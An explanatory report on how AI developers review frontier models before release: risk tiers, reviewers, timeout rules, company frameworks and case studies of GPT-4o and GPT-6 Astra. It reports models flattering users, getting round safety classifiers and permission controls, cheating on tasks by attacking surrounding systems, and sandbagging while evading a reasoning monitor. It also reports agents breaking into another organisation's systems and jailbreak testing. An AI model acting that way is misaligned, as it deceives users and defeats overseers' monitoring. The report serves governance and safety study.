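# Reviewing AI models before release: risk tiers, reviewers and time limits

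## What is reviewed before an AI model is released

Pre-release review is the process of deciding, based on test results, whether and how an AI developer releases a new model. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws and company policies define frontier models differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best.

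Developers need to review AI models before release because they cannot determine a model's abilities from its design alone. They have to test the finished model for a range of abilities, including dangerous ones such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The company that built the model and wants to sell it usually does most of the testing. Outside specialists and government institutes help test some models.

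### From the end of training to release

A developer may have several versions of a model to test before release. Engineers save copies, called snapshots, during training, and they often keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers want that version because when a model declines a question about viruses, they can't tell whether it could have answered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes how the company tested several snapshots, then based its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

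Review starts with capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do, especially in dangerous fields. Some tests run automatically. Anthropic gave its model two long virology tasks, and it scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. It met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, but even "low concern" required meeting them for all ten. Other tests need people. Anthropic's biology experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time.

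These numbers are not enough on their own to reach a verdict. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic also intends to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. Poor scores are also inconclusive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques may later allow users to do more with it.

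Heron's developer now compares the results with its risk tiers, categories that determine how much review or how many safeguards a release needs. OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattack. The lowest covers models that offer roughly what an attacker could find in public, or help with known methods. The highest covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems with no human involved. Suppose Heron falls in the middle tier, which covers models that would let a small group attack on a scale it could not otherwise manage. The developer then adds safeguards, measures that lower the risk from a capability. It can train Heron to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges), monitor for misuse, or restrict who gets access.

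Safeguards need their own tests. Red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, look for "jailbreaks", ways of getting round the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which is a good reason to back up refusals with classifiers and monitoring.

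Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has accounted for the safeguards. Developers judge it rather than compute it from a formula. Anthropic, for example, could not say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 would significantly help a person with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon. It assumed the model would, applied the matching protections, and judged the remaining catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". If Heron's residual risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses it again, and repeats this until the risk is acceptable or it gives up on the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mostly judge each kind of risk separately, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a model's release.

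Someone with authority then decides whether to release Heron. If they approve, the developer releases it with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A system card covers one release. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on all its models, so its system card for the September 2026 models describes what had changed since the August risk report.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra was the first of its models to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

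### Evaluation, review, approval and audit

Evaluation, review, approval and audit mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Evaluation means measuring the model. Review, when the word is used alone, means judging whether the tests were good enough, what the results mean and how much risk is left. Approval is permission to release the model. An audit checks whether the people involved followed the process and whether their claims about it are true.

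In an evaluation, a tester might find that the model Heron can complete 14 of 20 hacking tasks. In a review, a committee might decide that this score probably understates what Heron can do, because the testers had only three days, and that Heron belongs in a higher tier. An executive approves the release by signing it. In a later audit, an outsider might go through the records and discover that the committee never saw results for the final snapshot.

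The literature uses "evaluation" and related terms inconsistently. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in risk-management standards, measuring is part of "risk analysis", while "risk evaluation" means comparing the results with the criteria for acceptable risk, which is closer to review. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for the study of organisations as well as models. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work in which third parties with deep access to non-public information both verify a developer's claims and assess its practices against standards. A government institute that tests a model for a few weeks and reports the scores is not conducting an audit in that sense.

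It matters who tests a model, who judges the risks and who approves its release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which Amazon's testers report dangerous results to senior leaders, who both review the safeguards and make the go/no-go decision. Its assessors found no clear mention of anyone responsible for advising or challenging management on risk. The phrase "external testing" on a system card can also leave these roles unclear. Anthropic writes that its outside evaluators contribute to its risk judgements and launch decisions. They therefore help measure the risks and have some influence on how they are judged, but have no power to approve or refuse a release.

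### Kinds of release, and which ones a developer can undo

A developer's own staff and automated agents usually use a model first, when the public may not know it exists. Ziosi and colleagues find that far less is known about how companies decide to allow internal use than about how they decide on public releases, and cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack formal governance of it. One exception is OpenAI, which ran an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model stays within its instructions and limits, before internal use of Astra and could block that use based on the results. A company can switch off an internal model at once, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

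In a staged release, a small group gets the model first and wider groups get it later. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a few testers before extending them to more defenders. Anthropic instead maintains a standing division between users. Everyone can use Fable 5.1, and vetted users get Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but looser safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to extend Mythos to everyone. Under either arrangement, the developer can stop widening access or cut it back.

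General release opens the model to any customer. The developer can still withdraw access as long as the weights stay on servers it controls, and Anthropic had to do so in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed. It complied by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, and replied that the flaws found with it were minor and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and global access had returned by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

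A general release can be reversed, but doing so disrupts users. According to Anthropic, the model had reached hundreds of millions of people, who all lost access at once. Withdrawal also does not affect code or instructions that users have already obtained.

Publishing a model's weights is the only kind of release that nobody can undo. Anyone can copy the files, run them on their own machines and pass them on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer also loses most of its safeguards, because the filters and account checks on its own servers don't apply to copies run elsewhere. Training dangerous knowledge out of the model beforehand is a partial remedy at best. Ziosi and colleagues report that adversarial users can easily restore capabilities that developers had tried to remove. A developer can recall a model if the review before a general release was wrong, but not once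 the weights are published, so the review before publishing weights should be harder to pass.

### Five choices in every review

Whoever sets up a pre-release review makes five choices, sometimes by failing to make them.

1. What triggers the review. It could be any new model, a certain amount of computing power in training, a test score, or a change to a model already in use. Anthropic may skip its most laborious tests for models that do not push the frontier.
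2. Who conducts it. The candidates are the team that built the model, a separate team in the same company, a paid outsider, or a government body.
3. How long it has. The review window is the period before release during which a reviewer has access to the model. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments, and that launch dates put pressure on internal safety teams to sign off early.
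4. What the reviewer may do. Some reviewers can only report. Others can demand more safeguards, and a few can refuse.
5. What the timeout rule is. If the reviewer has not finished by the deadline, the developer may release anyway, or may not release, or the reviewer gets more time.

The fifth choice, what happens when the review period ends, can cancel the fourth, whether the reviewer can refuse a release. If a model can be released once the period ends without a decision, the developer can outwait a slow or understaffed reviewer, even one with the power to refuse. A reviewer without that power can still block a model by never finishing if the release has to wait for the review. Extending the period avoids both results only if someone limits the extensions.

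With the June 2026 order, the government used one of these powers without having settled the rest. It stopped the model, but Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and a basis in technical facts, but did not object to the power itself.

Medical and social researchers have worked under such arrangements for decades. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve most research on human subjects before it starts; in the UK and elsewhere the usual name is research ethics committee. People compare IRBs with the review of AI models because in both cases the risk to other people is judged before experts do something they are eager to do. IRBs also have long experience with sorting cases by risk, keeping the board independent and coping with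 delay, which are three of the hardest parts of the design. Unlike IRBs, however, outside testers of AI models have mostly been able only to measure and advise, without the power of approval.

### A short history, 2023 to 2025

Company safety frameworks came first. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first such policy that September. Its core was a promise that the developer would apply stated protections or hold a model back if the model reached a stated level of dangerous capability.

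Governments joined the effort to review AI models in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading developers recognised the importance of working together on tests before and after deployment. At the same meeting, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). However, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute the pre-release access they had agreed to.

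In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government published the commitments on 21 May (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the signatories to assess risks before deployment and define thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agree not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep it below those thresholds. The text covers the five choices unevenly, calling for outside evaluators "as appropriate" and setting no review window or timeout rule.

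The first US testing agreements followed on 29 August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to a framework for giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by the US standards agency NIST. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would offer feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement does not mention any power to stop a release.

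By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and lawmakers in California and the EU had begun to make parts of this voluntary practice mandatory. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and nine set out conditions under which the company would halt a planned deployment.

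## How developers decide whether to release a model

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision to release a model, while at Anthropic the chief executive and one other officer make it together. Advisers prepare the decision, and directors may look at it afterwards. The two companies differ in what advisers must write down, who can read it, and what directors can do if they disagree.

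### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold, for models that make known ways of causing severe harm much easier, and a "Critical" threshold, for models that make new ways possible.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests and collect the results in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by expert red teamers. Test scores alone don't determine the group's conclusion, because it also considers how sound the tests were.

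If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could happen, match each one to safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. They should note the limits of their evidence. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI asks the group to keep any further demands as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

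The group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject the recommendation, and it decides whether to accept the residual risk. It can also act without hearing from the group. OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by withholding a recommendation.

Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Members who keep objecting to launches therefore rely on the people whose launches are at stake to reappoint them. This makes their independence weak, though it doesn't prove that they hold back objections.

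The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Directors can use that power only if they learn of a problem before the launch. The framework gives them "visibility into processes" but does not commit OpenAI to alerting them whenever leadership rejects the group's advice. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which gives them a small check of their own.

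OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The document refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release, so the chief executive's authority is unchanged. OpenAI does not explain whether the Irish directors could hold back a European release that leadership had approved.

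The newer framework requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Someone who reopens the decision later can check whether any of those conditions has occurred.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each field and its reasoning for the decision. If the model is past the High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It may redact or summarise this information, and it does not promise to publish the two internal reports or the group's recommendation.

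### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, is built around the company's periodic Risk Reports. Internal experts draft each report, and other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release go ahead. Anthropic sets out no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

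The two officers approve the report before they send it to Anthropic's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They must include the internal comments, so directors and trustees see what staff objected to. Anthropic's directors are more likely than OpenAI's to hear that somebody disagreed, though OpenAI's have a clearer power to reverse a decision.

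Anthropic requires extra approval when the argument that rivals already impose similar risks, which it calls marginal risk analysis, plays a major role in a decision to release a risky model. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

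Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve any release that falls between reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed publicly, it must also publish an analysis of the new model's risks. But it can release a model without completing the full sequence of drafting, internal criticism and board notification.

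Outside reviewers also receive the report only after the two officers have approved it. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board sees the report.

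Anthropic has several ways for staff to find and report failures. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one director receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. Such checks have found problems. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes lists lapses in the policy's first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

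### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces this commitment to the policy's first version, published in 2023.

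Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, no longer contains that unconditional promise. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to commit to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

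Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case and it cannot yet match them. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

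That freedom helps an internal reviewer less than the old rule did. Under the old rule, a safety officer who wanted to stop a launch could point to a published promise and ask whether the company had met it. Now, outside the two special cases, the officer has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is justified. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is serious, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Requiring extra signatures for marginal risk analysis partly addresses this, because the two officers can't rely on the argument on their own.

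### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, staff write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Google names several such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, but does not specify which one decides in a given case. It publishes model cards, its equivalent of system cards.

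At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance make the final decision on whether to release a model. Under the company's Frontier Governance Framework, also of February 2025, staff assess the model before and after adding safeguards and send a recommendation to these officers or their delegates. Staff have to argue that the risk has been reduced to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft publishes information on the model's capabilities, limitations and risk classification.

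Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, research and product teams review the residual risk, and specialists from other fields join as needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, so it could not have recalled a model its leaders had wrongly approved.

xAI, in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, relied more on numbers. One condition for deployment was that the model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests in testing. The company intended to assign an owner to each risk, but it did not describe an advisory body like OpenAI's or name an official who signs. A numerical limit is easy to check, though somebody still has to decide whether the test covers the right requests. None of the four companies described a power of reversal as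 explicit as the one OpenAI gives its board.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day. It published an account of the failure on 2 May.

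According to that account, the update had gone through the usual checks. It did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk before, but no test in its launch process measured it.

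The company had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few experienced testers. It relied on the numbers and later called that the wrong decision. One cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded the model for pleasing people. The user trial had a similar bias because people often like being flattered. The ratings and the trial seemed to support each other, but the testers' doubts were the only evidence without this bias.

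OpenAI then promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them well and user trials looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let willing users try some models early.

The Safety Advisory Group's procedure might not have caught the update. The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published ten days earlier, covers three dangers, and sycophancy is not one of them. The framework applies to incremental updates mainly when they bring an unexpectedly large jump in capability. A developer with an elaborate procedure for catastrophic risks can still use a much simpler one to release an update to hundreds of millions of people.

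### Astra, August 2026

OpenAI was already slowing down when it began to worry about GPT-6 Astra. During a hacking test, its AI agents had broken into another organisation's systems. The company calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the AI platform involved, and Astra had no part in it. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

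On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing. It also said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

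Eleven days later, many of those activities were still on hold. Under the new requirements, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system paged the safety, security and research teams whenever it raised an alarm of the highest priority. The teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, and did not restart it until 28 August.

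For Critical models, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the revision as future work. During the episode, it drew up new requirements, stopped the work that fell short of them and continued the rest. It is debatable whether requirements written in August count as the specified standard or whether the rule required OpenAI to halt all further development. OpenAI decided this itself, which is a drawback of leaving a standard unwritten until a model reaches the level it covers.

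By 1 September, OpenAI had replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm finding. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. Company experts supervised Astra as it attacked a widely used browser, but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also broke through a hardened operating system's defences within 12 hours. OpenAI gave Astra the higher rating despite a less alarming result from Irregular, an outside security laboratory. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target.

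The evidence on safeguards was mostly favourable. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

Results were worse when testers told Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. This is a problem both for monitoring, which the company uses as a safeguard, and for capability tests, which it uses to set the risk level. UK AISI also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but had too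 little time to test whether it would do so when working as an agent.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite those documented weaknesses. It argued that they had appeared mainly when testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying customers would follow within days. Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to write a demonstration exploit with the ordinary safeguards, and 92% with the access meant for vetted defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the ordinary safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

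OpenAI launched GPT-4o even though testers had a doubt they could not quantify, but it stopped work on Astra because it had no proof that the model was safe. This difference in how it treated uncertainty is due in large part to the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI had identified the danger and described the threshold before anyone had a product to defend.

### The dispute over executive override

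Critics of these arrangements object that the people who gain most from a launch can overrule the people who assess its dangers. At OpenAI, leadership picks the advisers, can ignore their advice and accepts the remaining risk on everyone else's behalf. Some former employees have complained that commercial pressure outweighs safety concerns in practice. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had taken second place to products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

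One reason to let an executive decide is that someone has to be accountable for the result, and a committee can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody is. Another is that an advisory group with a veto could stall a launch indefinitely. A chief executive who can act without the group can also stop a model after learning of a danger, without waiting for a meeting.

OpenAI can also point to its delay of Astra, which was expensive. The company wrote afterwards that developing such models requires "a willingness to slow down". This is good evidence that its leaders will accept such delays. It is much weaker evidence about how they would use their power to override the Safety Advisory Group, because nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the two disagreed about Astra. Critics worry about cases in which executives want to release a model against the group's advice, and the public record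 contains no clear example of how OpenAI handles one.

Anthropic faces a similar complaint because its chief executive is one of the two people who sign. The same two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. As the February 2026 revision shows, executives who find a commitment too restrictive can ask the board to remove it. Anthropic responds that it publishes and explains every change, so outsiders can at least see which commitments have been removed.

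Companies could settle much of the disagreement without giving advisers a veto. They could record every recommendation that executives reject, along with the executives' reasons, and send this record to the directors before the launch. Anthropic and OpenAI could both do this without giving up much control. Anthropic already passes on internal criticism, but after approval. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, but commits only to letting its directors ask for them.

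### How to tell from a system card whether review mattered

A system card can report hundreds of tests without showing whether any of them affected the release. The best sign that they did is a change, such as a delayed launch, a retrained model, or a function withheld from most users. Astra's card and the announcements before it describe all three, and some of these changes have dates that a reader can check against news reports from the time. If the card for a model like Heron lists 40 evaluations and no consequence of any of them, a reader cannot tell from the card alone whether the review found nothing wrong or the launch was settled beforehand.

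It also helps to look for the recommendation and the decision separately. OpenAI covers both in one sentence of Astra's card, saying that the internal Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient. A reader can't tell from this what the group recommended. The group may have recommended release outright, attached conditions that leadership accepted, or asked for more time and been refused.

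A score means more if the developer set the passing threshold before seeing the result. OpenAI admits that it was difficult to set thresholds for three new biology tests aimed at the Critical level. It calls the ones it chose preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra was on the safe side of each threshold, in most cases by a wide margin. That is reassuring, but it deserves less weight than a result measured against an established threshold.

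Unfavourable results are informative too, especially if the developer explains what it did about them. OpenAI openly reported Astra's greater ability to evade monitoring, listing it among the most important findings at the top of the card. It said it would keep investigating and develop ways of checking models that don't depend on reading their reasoning. Those plans are for later models, so readers have to judge whether the other safeguards were enough for Astra.

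According to the card's change log, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests on 9 September, six days after the release, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It later corrected health scores and added two smaller models. Making such corrections is a good habit, but the reasoning now on the page may differ from what readers had on launch day, so anyone judging the original decision should look for the first version.

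Anthropic's cards are best read alongside its Risk Reports. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report. It must also review the decisions it made between reports to use powerful models internally, and say whether those decisions still look reasonable. Readers can compare that review with what the company wrote at the time, but only months after the model went into use.

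## Which releases get a full review

A developer that releases something new every few weeks cannot give each release the treatment OpenAI gave Astra. It has to sort them, and most developers do this by risk tier, much as ethics boards sort studies into exempt, expedited and full-board review. A release's tier determines whether anyone reviews it and what safeguards it needs before it goes out.

Deciding whether to review a release and deciding which safeguards it needs call for different rules. The rule that starts a review has to be easy to apply, and it should err towards reviewing too many releases, because nobody examines the ones it misses. The rule that sets the safeguards can be slower and more exacting, because by then somebody is studying the model. A developer can have demanding safeguards for dangerous models and still release a dangerous update without them because no rule required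 anyone to test the update.

### What triggers a review

The simplest trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations. Above that figure, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer knows its compute before training ends, and the figure is hard to dispute. But compute measures only the training, so it doesn't change when the developer gives the model a web browser or removes a safeguard.

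Some rules also consider the developer's size. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggests covering companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This spares university groups and small firms the cost of compliance, but it also exempts a small firm that fine-tunes another developer's powerful open-weight model.

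Measured capability is closer to what people worry about. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared have capability thresholds, and the US government has a secret one for its covered models. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs a full review. OpenAI handles this by running automated tests on every model its Preparedness Framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a preset score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level. A high score can prompt a deep dive.

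A developer can also base the decision on how much has changed since its last review. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better training methods) of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Such a rule is less reliable if the earlier review was poor.

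OpenAI combines several triggers. Its Preparedness Framework applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. OpenAI gives examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release
- agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only its own staff use them
- new features, customer fine-tuning or published weights, if these make the existing reports a poor fit
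- updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) with unexpectedly large gains in capability

The advisory group settles unclear cases. This is a good rule because somebody has to check whether the old paperwork still describes the model being released, but the rule depends heavily on that person's judgement.

### OpenAI's levels and tiers

OpenAI tracks a danger under the Preparedness Framework only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release and tighter security during development. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development.

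Most of the thresholds depend on terms such as "meaningful" or "reasonably hardened", but the Critical level for AI self-improvement is more specific. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California and EU law, sets a much lower threshold for harm. It includes risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. It also has three tiers instead of two levels. The tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are as follows.

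| Tier | What the model can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives little advantage over public information or search engines, or gives experts minor help | Finds relevant papers, troubleshoots common failures, gives step-by-step procedures |
| 2 | Gives someone with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Gives accurate, detailed advice similar to a specialist's, which a layperson would struggle to find and could use to fix problems |
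| 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Discovers new agents, or carries out the whole path from design to deployment |

Tier 2 closely follows OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry, and tier 3 closely follows its Critical level. The 2021 baseline matters because, if OpenAI instead compared each model with the chatbots already on the market, a long series of small improvements could make weapons much easier to build without any one model reaching the threshold. The upper tiers leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, despite the category's name. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

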